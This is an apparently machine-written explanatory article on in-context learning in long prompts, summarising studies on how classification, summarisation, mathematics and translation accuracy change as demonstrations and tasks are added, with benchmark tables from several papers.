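# In-context learning in long prompts: how accuracy changes as demonstrations and tasks accumulate

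## What does it mean to learn from a prompt, and how can a prompt become too long?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to perform a task from instructions and examples in its prompt, the text a user supplies, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The older way to teach a model a new task is to train it further, which changes the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, described ICL at length. GPT-3's prompts had room for roughly ten to a hundred examples. Prompts can now be several hundred times longer, so a user can fill one with thousands of examples of a single task, or with examples of dozens of tasks one after another. Experiments have found that the extra examples can make a model perform worse, long before the prompt runs out of room.

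### A small prompt, written out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To use such a model as a classifier, a user writes a text whose natural continuation is the right label. This one sorts headlines into two topics:

```
Label each headline as Sport or Business.

Headline: Late goal sends Rovers into the final
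Topic: Sport

Headline: Chipmaker cuts its profit forecast
Topic: Business

Headline: Sprinter breaks a 20-year-old record
Topic: Sport

Headline: Two banks agree to merge
Topic: Business

Headline: Club sells its stadium to pay off debts
Topic:
```

The whole prompt comes to roughly 100 tokens. The first line is the instruction. Each of the four solved headlines is a demonstration, meaning an input together with its correct output, and the unsolved headline at the end is the test input. The model's answer is whichever label has the higher probability as the next token. Xu, Ye and Ren (2024), in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, write such a prompt as

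p = d ⊕ x₁ ⊕ y₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₖ ⊕ yₖ

where d is the instruction, each x is an input, each y its output, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. The prediction for a new input is then ŷ = LM(x_test | p), the output of the language model LM conditioned on the prompt. LM itself is the same before and after.

Without the four demonstrations, the prompt would contain only an instruction and a question, making it zero-shot. A prompt with one demonstration is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

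Researchers count shots in two ways. Brown and colleagues counted all the demonstrations in the prompt, while Xu and colleagues count shots per class, meaning the number of demonstrations for each possible label, with every label appearing equally often. The headline prompt has four shots on the first count and two per class on the second. The gap widens with the number of labels. A task with 14 labels at 8 shots per class has 112 demonstrations.

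The demonstrations may do little more than show the model which labels to use and where to put them, since any large model was trained on many sports reports. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it already knows. Demonstrations can also add information. The last headline above, about a club's finances, fits both topics, and the instruction does not determine which label is right, but a fifth demonstration that filed a similar story under Business would. Across 16 classification tasks, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 70.7% with instructions alone and 87.5% with eight demonstrations per class.

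### How the model uses the text

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. GPT-3's was 2,048. The leading models of autumn 2026 accept about a million. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million.

Inside the window, the mechanism that connects one part of the text to another is attention. The model keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text, and recomputes these vectors layer by layer. At each step, position t takes a weighted average over itself and everything before it:

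outputₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ = 1

Here v₁ to vₜ are vectors computed from the positions up to t, and the weights a₁ to aₜ depend on how relevant each position is to position t, which the model also computes from the vectors. In the headline prompt, much of the weight at the final "Topic:" might fall on the labels of the demonstrations that most resemble the stadium story. Because the weights must add up to one, giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the others. Explanations that attribute long-prompt failures to attention dilution start from this constraint.

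The average at each position also excludes later text, so adding material to the end of a prompt leaves the vectors for everything before it unchanged.

The model retains nothing from a prompt after it answers. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its interface as stateless by default, so a program must resend the full history with every request to continue a conversation. A provider may cache the vectors computed for the start of a prompt, but this only avoids recomputing them. The prompt therefore grows with every turn of the conversation.

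### Two ways for a prompt to grow

A prompt can be too long to fit in a model's context window. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with its window of 16,000 tokens, could not take the longest prompts that Xu and colleagues built. A prompt can also be too long when it fits easily but produces worse answers than a shorter one would.

There are two ways to reach that length with demonstrations. One is to add demonstrations of the same task. The other is to add further tasks, each with its own instruction and demonstrations, so that the prompt becomes a task stream (the setting that Xu and colleagues call Lifelong ICL). They varied both, using classification tasks with fewer than 20 labels and input texts of under 1,000 tokens:

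| 16 tasks, shots per class rising | Tokens | 2 shots per class, tasks rising | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shot | 4,000 | 8 tasks | 4,000 |
| 2 shots | 8,000 | 16 tasks | 8,000 |
| 4 shots | 16,000 | 32 tasks | 15,000 |
| 8 shots | 32,000 | 64 tasks | 25,000 |

Sixteen tasks at 8 shots fill about 32,000 tokens, or 2,000 per task, so one round of demonstrations, with one for every label, takes about 250 tokens. At that rate, 64 tasks at 2 shots would also fill 32,000 tokens. They fill only about 25,000 because the 48 added tasks are shorter, at about 350 tokens each compared with 500 for the original 16. Xu and colleagues stopped at 32,000 tokens to limit computation, and estimated that 64 tasks at 8 shots would take about 128,000, an eighth of a current context window.

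There are good reasons to expect that adding demonstrations of the headline task will affect accuracy differently from adding other tasks. Another demonstration of the headline task may cover a borderline case or a rare label, but it lengthens the prompt, and further demonstrations eventually become redundant. A block of demonstrations for another task, such as detecting spam, provides no direct evidence about the headline task. It may help indirectly by making the question-and-answer layout more familiar, but it also introduces other labels and another rule, and the model has to pick out the one rule that applies. It also reduces the share of relevant material in the prompt. With blocks of equal size, the demonstrations relevant to a given question make up a sixteenth of a 16-task stream and a 64th of a 64-task stream, and the first block in the larger stream is some 25,000 tokens away from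 the question.

The left half of the table does not isolate the first kind of growth. Xu and colleagues increase the number of shots for all 16 tasks together, so for every token added to the task under test, about 15 go to other tasks. Measuring the effect of more demonstrations alone requires prompts that contain a single task. Accuracy on such a prompt is called single-task accuracy, and accuracy on the same task with the same demonstrations inside a stream is called stream accuracy.

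### Forgetting, transfer and interference

Much of the vocabulary for how tasks affect one another comes from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that trains one model on a series of tasks in turn. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on old ones. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual measures. Forgetting is the largest drop in performance on a task over the course of training, averaged over the training stages. For example, a model that scores 85% on a task just after training on it and 70% after training on three more has forgotten 15 points. Backward transfer is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it is positive when later tasks improve performance on an earlier one. Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps with a task the model has not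 yet trained on.

Applied to prompts, the general term "interference" means a change in performance on one task caused by other material in the same prompt. The change is called positive transfer if accuracy rises and negative transfer if it falls.

Psychologists who study human memory call interference retroactive when newer material disrupts memory of older material, and proactive when older material disrupts memory of newer material. In a classic experiment, a person learns that "lamp" goes with "river", and later that "lamp" goes with "glove". Retroactive interference makes "river" harder to recall, while proactive interference does the same to "glove". In people, retroactive interference is usually stronger in tests of this type, though the result depends on the set-up. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) adapted this design for language models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. They gave 39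 models streams in which each category, such as "visual art", received one value after another, and asked for either the first value or the latest. The stream was identical in both conditions, so the tests of retroactive and proactive interference differed only in the question.

In-context forgetting is a drop in a model's accuracy on an earlier task after later material joins the prompt. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, as Xu and colleagues note, but the causes differ. Training on a new task alters the same weights that encoded the old one. The old examples are usually no longer available, and the lost skill may come back only with more training. In a prompt, every demonstration of the earlier task remains unchanged, and deleting the other tasks restores the model's single-task accuracy. The failure must therefore lie in how the model uses the text in its prompt.

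In retroactive interference, later tasks cannot change the vectors computed for earlier demonstrations, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The errors must therefore arise when the model processes the repeated instruction and the test input and has to use the right block among many. Proactive interference can also arise before that point, because the vectors for later demonstrations depend on the text of earlier tasks.

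### Finding a needle

For several years the standard evidence that a model could handle long prompts was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester plants one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that the sentence answers. A typical needle is "The special magic number is 12345", hidden among essays by the investor Paul Graham. The original slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report results for GPT-4 at every combination of 15 needle depths and 15 document lengths, which ranged from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall began to fall in the longer documents when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, tested on a finer grid reaching 200,000 tokens, got steadily worse as the text grew.

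Developers soon closed that gap. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports recall of 27% for Claude 2.1 under such conditions, above 99% for its successor, Claude 3 Opus, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wherever the needle is placed in a million tokens. Of the eight small open models that Xu and colleagues put through the original test, six scored 100% and the other two 95.3%.

One of the six was Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. It averaged 57.7% accuracy in a stream of 16 tasks at 8 shots, compared with 75.5% when the prompt held only the demonstrations for the task being tested. Its pass rate, the share of cases in which the stream did not make it significantly worse, was 38.8%. Newer models show a similar gap. In 2025 Chroma, which sells a database for text retrieval and so has a stake in the result, reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input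 grew, even on simple tasks.

Part of the explanation is that the model only has to copy a needle. The number 12345 appears in the prompt, next to the words that the question repeats. No line of the headline prompt contains the answer for the stadium story, so the model has to infer the boundary between the labels from several demonstrations and then apply it to a text it has not seen.

The needle is also easy to pick out because it has nothing to do with the text around it, and attention is best at picking out matching passages. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compared ways of processing long texts in models with three billion weights. Ordinary attention over the whole text did far better than the alternatives on needle tests, which the paper attributes to its nearly lossless recall. A high needle score therefore confirms a strength that the architecture was already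 likely to have.

The haystack also contains nothing that competes with the needle. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) added competing material but kept the task otherwise easy. Models read a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "landform: plain" followed later by "landform: dune", and then had to give the latest value of each key named in the question. As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. All but one of the models in the medium-sized group went from perfect scores to zero, and most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. Accuracy also fell when the input length stayed constant and only the amount of competing material increased, so length alone cannot account for the decline.

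Their task is still copying, so it doesn't directly test whether a model can learn a rule from examples. But a task stream is more like their stream of updates than like an essay with a stray sentence in it, because its blocks share one layout and some share a subject. For example, the pool that Xu and colleagues drew on includes four datasets of reviews to classify as positive or negative.

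## Does accuracy on one classification task keep rising as demonstrations are added?

Accuracy usually rises up to a point as demonstrations are added, and on tasks with dozens of labels that point is often hundreds of demonstrations. Beyond it, some models maintain their accuracy out to 128,000 tokens, while others drop by tens of percentage points.

Two studies reported seemingly opposite results. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy kept rising as they added up to 2,000 demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025; first circulated in 2024), in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*, found that on tasks with 28 to 174 labels, most models either peaked early or failed outright.

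### The two experiments

Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets with 20 to 28 tokens per demonstration. TREC sorts questions into 6 types, and TREC-fine sorts the same questions into 50. NLU, Banking-77 and Clinic-150 sort requests to a digital assistant or a bank by what the user wants, with 68, 77 and 151 labels. The models, all with about seven billion weights, were Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 with context windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. For each dataset, they shuffled the training set ten times, put the first n examples of each shuffle into the prompt, and averaged the accuracy on 250 test inputs. They used constrained decoding, which allows the model to output only valid labels.

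The three versions of Llama 2 scored as follows when the prompt held as many demonstrations as would fit (their number is in parentheses):

| Window | TREC, 6 labels | Banking-77, 77 labels | Clinic-150, 151 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 80.5% (140) | 56.4% (100) | 60.9% (145) |
| 32,000 tokens | 93.1% (1,129) | 82.4% (838) | 84.4% (1,169) |
| 80,000 tokens | 90.0% (2,000) | 88.0% (1,750) | 89.3% (2,000) |

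The rows come from models with different further training, which may account for part of the rise. But the three models had mostly similar accuracy on prompts short enough for all of them. With the 80,000-token version alone, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets.

Bertsch and colleagues defined the saturation point as the smallest number of demonstrations they tested at which a model reached 95% of its best accuracy. The 80,000-token Llama 2 reached it at 75 demonstrations on TREC, 500 on TREC-fine and NLU, 750 on Banking-77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150. That is roughly 7 to 13 demonstrations per label, so a task with more labels needs a longer prompt to saturate. When the researchers deleted a random half of the labels, this model's saturation point fell from 43% to 29% of the window on Banking-77 and from 50% to 23% on Clinic-150.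 On the tasks with fewer labels, halving them sometimes raised the saturation point, so something besides label count matters too. Accuracy stayed flat past saturation, and with randomly chosen demonstrations no model ended more than 2.3 points below its best on any of the five datasets.

Agarwal and colleagues reported similar gains in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), where Google's Gemini 1.5 beat its few-shot results in both classification and generation. *AdapShot* (2026), a paper on choosing how many demonstrations to use, describes their improvements from hundreds of examples as substantial.

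Li and colleagues built their benchmark, LongICLBench, from harder material. Each prompt contained one to five demonstrations per class. Every model saw the same demonstrations, with labels balanced and in random order, and was tested on 500 inputs spread evenly over the labels. Eleven of the 15 models were open, most with six or seven billion parameters. The others were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

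One of the six datasets is BANKING77, the bank requests that Bertsch and colleagues also used. In TacRED the model names the relation between two entities in a sentence, and in DialogRE it names the relations between several pairs in a dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*. In Discovery it chooses which of 174 connecting words or phrases belongs between two sentences. In GoEmotions it classifies Reddit comments by emotion, and in Few-NERD it finds the names in a paragraph and gives their types. The scores below are percentages. They measure accuracy for BANKING77 and Discovery, and F1 for the two relation tasks. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

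| Task, prompt length and model | 1 shot per class | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, 2,000–14,000 tokens: GPT-4-turbo | 73.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| BANKING77: Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 43.8 | 26.0 |
| TacRED, 4,000–18,000 tokens: GPT-4-turbo | 74.4 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| TacRED: Claude 3 Opus | 68.7 | 74.1 | 35.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| DialogRE, 8,000–32,000 tokens: GPT-4-turbo | 42.9 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
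| DialogRE: Claude 3 Opus | 16.8 | 30.3 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Discovery, 10,000–50,000 tokens: GPT-4-turbo | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discovery: Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Random guessing would score 0.6% on Discovery. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro scored clearly above that, reaching 14.0% with one demonstration per class, but its accuracy fell to 2.8% with five.

### Why the curves differ

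Both studies ran a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token window on the bank requests, the only dataset they share. Li and colleagues measured 30.2% accuracy with 77 demonstrations, 70.4% with 154 and 77.2% with 385, and Bertsch and colleagues measured 82.4% with 838. These results could all lie on one rising curve.

Li and colleagues stopped at five shots per class, before most of the saturation points that Bertsch and colleagues found. Stopping early can hide a later gain, but it cannot explain why Claude 3 Opus lost more than half its accuracy on BANKING77 over the same prompts on which GPT-4-turbo gained 11 points. That difference must come from the models. Some of the open models also received prompts longer than they supported. Gemma-7B, which supports 8,000 tokens, scored 44% on Few-NERD at 5,000 and 9,000 tokens and zero at 14,000. Bertsch and colleagues kept every prompt within the length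 the model was trained to handle.

Gemma-7B also scored zero on BANKING77 at 2,000 tokens, well inside its window. A model that gave the same valid label every time would have scored 1.3%, so Gemma was almost certainly giving answers that weren't among the 77 labels. Li and colleagues told the models in the prompt to answer with a label from the demonstrations, in the exact format. Constrained decoding would have ruled out any other answer. When Bertsch and colleagues removed this constraint from their Llama 2 models, accuracy dropped, especially on tasks with many labels, though the curves kept their general shape. Some of the failures in LongICLBench are therefore probably failures to produce a valid answer rather than failures to learn the task.

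Label count doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy between tasks. Qwen2.5-7B reached 93.2% on Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, while almost every model failed on Discovery, which has 174. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap either. On GoEmotions, which has 28 labels, GPT-4-turbo fell from 36.5% to 32.0% as the shots per class increased from one to five, even though five shots per class fill only 4,000 tokens.

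The tasks also differ in how much the input reveals about the label. In Banking-77, a model can often match a query to its label by wording, as with "My physical card is not working" and "card not working". Discovery's labels are 174 connectives that can't be matched this way, and several would probably fit a given pair of sentences. DialogRE has long demonstrations, at 226 tokens each, and one input can require several relations in the right order.

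Bertsch and colleagues also tested TacRED and Discovery. Accuracy on TacRED fell between 1 and 10 demonstrations in total, and accuracy on Discovery was near zero at every length. They left such tasks out of their analysis because a failure that begins with so few demonstrations does not come from a long prompt. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of length, but it restricts their result to tasks on which a few demonstrations already help.

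The two groups also chose different baselines. Bertsch and colleagues mainly compared each model with its own results at fewer demonstrations. By that standard GPT-4-turbo did well on LongICLBench too, since its score rose on three of the four tasks in the table. Li and colleagues compared their results with those of the best specialised systems, which scored 94.4% on BANKING77, 77.1% on DialogRE and 87.4% on Discovery. GPT-4-turbo fell short of all three, though its 84.2% on TacRED beat the specialised system's 76.8%. The gap on Discovery partly reflects a difference in data, since the dataset holds at least 10,000 examples of each connective and the longest prompt showed five.

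### Order and grouping

A random order becomes safer as the prompt grows. Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the demonstrations and counted how many predictions changed, and with 1,000 demonstrations the share was less than half of what it was with 10. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, repeated the test with five random orders and likewise found little variation on classification tasks. (On reasoning tasks the variation grew with more demonstrations.)

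Sorting the demonstrations by label changes accuracy little when there are few of them, because most labels appear only once or twice. With 1,169 demonstrations of Clinic-150, sorting lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama 2 by 25.7 points, and the drop grew with the length of the prompt.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on TacRED with three shots per class, which makes 123 demonstrations and about 10,000 tokens. They placed the demonstrations in random order and then grouped them by relation. In the earlier version of their paper, *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024), grouping lowered Mistral-7B's score from 51.6% to 5.1%, GPT-4-turbo's from 79.5% to 59.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 79.6% to 57.3%. ChatGLM3-6B, which was weaker to begin with, lost only 3.3 points.

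When demonstrations were grouped by label, Mistral-7B and another open model, InternLM2-7B, could handle only the labels whose groups came at the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues describe this as a bias towards labels that appear late. A model with this bias predicts the last labels too often and the early ones hardly at all. Random mixing hides the bias because every label sometimes appears near the end. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini also lost accuracy with grouping, but their loss didn't depend on where a label appeared, so recency bias can't be the whole cause.

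Li and colleagues suggest that blocks of demonstrations with the same label reinforce a model's existing preference for certain positions. Bertsch and colleagues instead suggest that a demonstration is more useful when the model has processed it next to demonstrations with other labels, and that this effect only works over short distances. On this view, a bank request labelled "card not working" is more useful if a request about a lost card came just before it. Both explanations could be true, and neither group tested them against each other. A task stream also groups demonstrations into blocks, but by task rather than by label.

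### Do the demonstrations have to be read together?

Longer prompts could raise accuracy in two ways. First, the test input has more demonstrations to attend to, and some of them will resemble it closely. Second, the vectors for the 500th demonstration depend on the 499 earlier ones, so the model might refine its rule with each demonstration.

Bertsch and colleagues separated the two by restricting attention. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and blocked most of the attention between them, while the test input could still attend to every demonstration. On Banking-77, with 500 demonstrations in blocks of 50, the 80,000-token Llama 2 scored:

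| What each demonstration could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| everything before it (normal attention) | 80.0% |
| its own block only | 18.7% |
| its own block and the one before | 51.2% |
| its own block and the first block of the prompt | 62.2% |
| its own block, the first block and the one before | 75.1% |
| its own block, the first block and the two before | 77.5% |

The first block matters because models of this type pay a lot of attention to the opening of a text, whatever it contains, and work badly without it. With that block and two neighbouring blocks available, the model kept 97% of its normal accuracy, although the last demonstration could attend to at most 199 others instead of 499.

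Bertsch and colleagues then varied the size and number of the blocks separately, using the 32,000-token Llama 2. Blocks of fewer than 10 demonstrations gave accuracy near zero, and adding more of them did not help. With larger blocks, adding more raised accuracy steeply, even though each demonstration had no more context than before. They conclude that most of the gain comes from having more demonstrations to look up. If so, a provider could process a large set in pieces and store the results, with little need for a model that reads the whole set at once.

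The test is limited because the demonstrations were far from independent. Each could attend to about 200 others, in its own block of 50 and three more blocks, which is between two and three per label on Banking-77. The inputs were also short requests containing words that suggest the label, and looking up a similar case works best on that kind of input.

### Retrieval and finetuning as alternatives

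If accuracy comes mostly from looking up similar examples, a program could find those examples before the model runs. Retrieval searches the training set for the examples most like each test input and puts only those in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the test input and gives rare words more weight. On Banking-77, choosing demonstrations with BM25 instead of at random raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held one demonstration and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. Across datasets, the advantage in the longest prompts was at most 5 points.

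Retrieved demonstrations still gave higher accuracy than random ones. On Banking-77, the original Llama 2, with its 4,000-token window, reached 93.2% with retrieved demonstrations, while the 80,000-token version reached at most 88.1% with random ones. But retrieval draws on the whole training set, which has 10,003 examples for Banking-77, and every test input needs its own prompt. A random set stays the same for all inputs, so the provider can cache it.

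That saving has made random selection the default in work with long prompts, as *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes, though few researchers have checked whether it is the best choice. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that keeps a large random set in the cache and adds a few examples similar to each test input. Chung and colleagues found that, averaged over five models, the most similar demonstrations consistently did better on Banking-77 than the least similar ones.

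The other alternative to ICL is finetuning, which trains the model further on the same examples. Bertsch and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 both by adjusting all its weights and by LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. With few examples, ICL generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never caught up even with more data. Full finetuning on far more examples than fit in a prompt gave the highest accuracy on most datasets. The exception was Clinic-150, the dataset with the most labels, where neither method beat ICL at the same number of examples. The researchers used the test set to pick the best point in each finetuning run, which favours finetuning, so ICL's lead with small data is if anything understated. Finetuning can still be the better choice because a finetuned model doesn't have to process 1,000 demonstrations with every question.

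### What later models do

The most direct rerun is *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of long-prompt tasks that includes all five of these classification datasets. It tested 59 models at prompt lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, giving every label the same number of demonstrations and replacing the label names with numbers. A model can't guess what "17" means, so it has to learn each label from the prompt. On the 151-label task, an 8,000-token prompt fits only about two demonstrations per label, so accuracy has plenty of room to rise with a longer prompt. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports scores on the same tests for Evon-Base, a model focused on Indian languages.

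| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 81.0 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 28.1 |
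| Evon-Base (2026) | 59.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 |

Both patterns from 2024 appear in this table, on the same tasks and with the same scoring. That settles part of the earlier dispute, because differences in datasets or decoding cannot explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 46 points while Llama-3.1-8B gained 13. The decline also varies within a model family. At 128,000 tokens, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 48.4% and the August version scored 86.3%. Yen and colleagues note that many open models beat the commercial ones on these tasks, and suggest that heavy instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may weaken ICL.

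The same models can gain accuracy on classification while losing the ability to find a single item. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the open model Mistral-Nemo rose from 68.6% to 84.0% on the classification tasks but fell from 99.9% to 14.6% on HELMET's recall tests, which are harder versions of the needle test. Evon-Base fell from 95.9% to 14.0% on recall while its classification score rose by more than 20 points. If models classify by looking up demonstrations, these results suggest that the lookup can be imprecise. A recall question has one right passage, but a 128,000-token prompt holds dozens of demonstrations for each label, so a model can miss most of them and still find enough to classify correctly.

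Tasks with more labels again tend to benefit from more demonstrations. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models improved steadily on classification as demonstrations were added, up to 128. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, accuracy levelled off at 16 to 32 demonstrations on a yes-or-no version of the task but was still improving at 128 on a version with several classes. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), every model improved up to 16,000 tokens on tasks where a similar example gives the answer, but most had trouble beyond 32,000.

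Stronger models gain less from added demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations of Clinic-150, this time without constrained decoding, and accuracy flattened early. Part of the initial gain came from the models learning which labels existed. The number of invalid labels they produced kept falling after accuracy stopped rising.

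*MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models improve only slightly at classifying rows of tables as demonstrations are added. Between 8 and 512 demonstrations, OpenAI's o3-mini improved by about 1.8% overall but declined from 64 onwards, and GPT-5-mini improved by about 4.7%. A model that the project trained further on prompts full of demonstrations improved by more than 15% over the same range, so the added rows probably contained useful information that o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did not use.

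## Does the answer depend on the kind of task?

Classification gains more from added demonstrations than any other task researchers have compared with it, so the classification curves from Bertsch and colleagues and from *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* are a poor guide to other tasks. Summarization improves slowly, mathematics improves only for some models, and translation often doesn't improve.

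### Twenty-one tasks in one set-up

The widest comparison is *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, by Kaijian Zou, Muhammad Khalifa and Lu Wang. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and eleven open models with 3.8 to 123 billion weights, all from 2024. For each task, they filled prompts of increasing length, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with demonstrations, repeating examples when the training set ran out. They used up to 200 test inputs per task and three random seeds.

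| Kind of task | Examples | Trend for the open models as the prompt grew |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | bank requests, question types | rose steadily for every model |
| Summarisation | BBC news articles | rose, but by less and less |
| Mathematics | school and competition problems | rose clearly only for Qwen2, up to 16,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1, up to 64,000 |
| Science | multiple-choice questions | flat at school level, mixed at graduate level |
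| Symbol puzzles | sorting words, closing brackets | flat for sorting; for brackets, rose to 16,000 tokens and then fell |
| Translation | English and three other languages | flat on average |

GoEmotions, a classification task that sorts Reddit comments by emotion, was an exception. Its scores went up and down with no trend. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since people often disagree about which emotion a comment expresses.

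The translation result conflicts with earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving at Kurdish and Tamil translation as they added demonstrations. Zou and colleagues suspect the results differ because the open models handle some languages better than others. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), a study of languages with little training data, cites earlier findings that using the most demonstrations doesn't always give the best results, even when there are hundreds.

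### Looking up and learning

To find out why classification stands apart, Zou and colleagues used BM25 to rank the demonstrations in each prompt by their similarity to the test input. They deleted either the most similar 10% or the least similar 10%, and compared the results:

ratio = score without the least similar 10% ÷ score without the most similar 10%

The ratio is a model's accuracy without the demonstrations least similar to the question, divided by its accuracy without the most similar ones. It is averaged over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 80% in the first case and 64% in the second, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model relies on demonstrations similar to the question. A ratio near 1 means that it makes little difference which ones are removed.

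The classification tasks had high ratios, though DialogRE's was lower than the others. A puzzle about naming the shape that a string of drawing commands produces, which is effectively a classification task, also had a high ratio. Mathematics, summarisation and the remaining tasks had ratios close to 1. Zou and colleagues call the high-ratio tasks "similar-sample learning" and the others "all-sample learning".

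Deleting the most similar demonstrations can remove the only ones with the right label, which would inflate the ratio. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced them with dissimilar demonstrations that had the same labels. Classification scores fell less than they had with deletion, so missing labels had caused part of the damage, but the scores still fell more than those on other tasks. In a further test on bank and assistant requests, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did almost as well with only the most similar 10% of the demonstrations as with all of them, and at 64,000 tokens the scores were equal. This fits the finding by Bertsch and colleagues that models classify mostly by looking up similar cases.

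The name "all-sample learning" is less well supported, because a model that ignored its demonstrations would also have a ratio of 1. Zou and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.1 70B by lengthening the prompt with copies of its first demonstrations instead of new ones. Copies gave worse scores than new demonstrations on mathematics, summarisation, two of the puzzles and graduate-level science with written explanations. On school-level science, word sorting and graduate-level science without explanations, copies did just as well, so the model learned nothing extra from the new demonstrations.

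That left nine non-lookup tasks on which new demonstrations helped at least one model. The scores below are averages of accuracy, F1 and, for summaries, a measure of word overlap, so they are useful mainly for comparing a model with itself.

| Tasks and model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lookup tasks: Qwen2 72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
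| Mistral Large | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Nine other tasks: Qwen2 72B | 47.4 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 13.9 |
| Mistral Large | 57.1 | 56.4 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 |

As prompts grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, these models gained 28 to 37 points on the lookup tasks and at most 7 on the others. Part of the difference comes from how much a 1,000-token prompt can already show the model. It has room for fewer than 60 demonstrations of Clinic-150, so it leaves out most of the labels, whereas two or three worked mathematics problems are enough to show a model the format.

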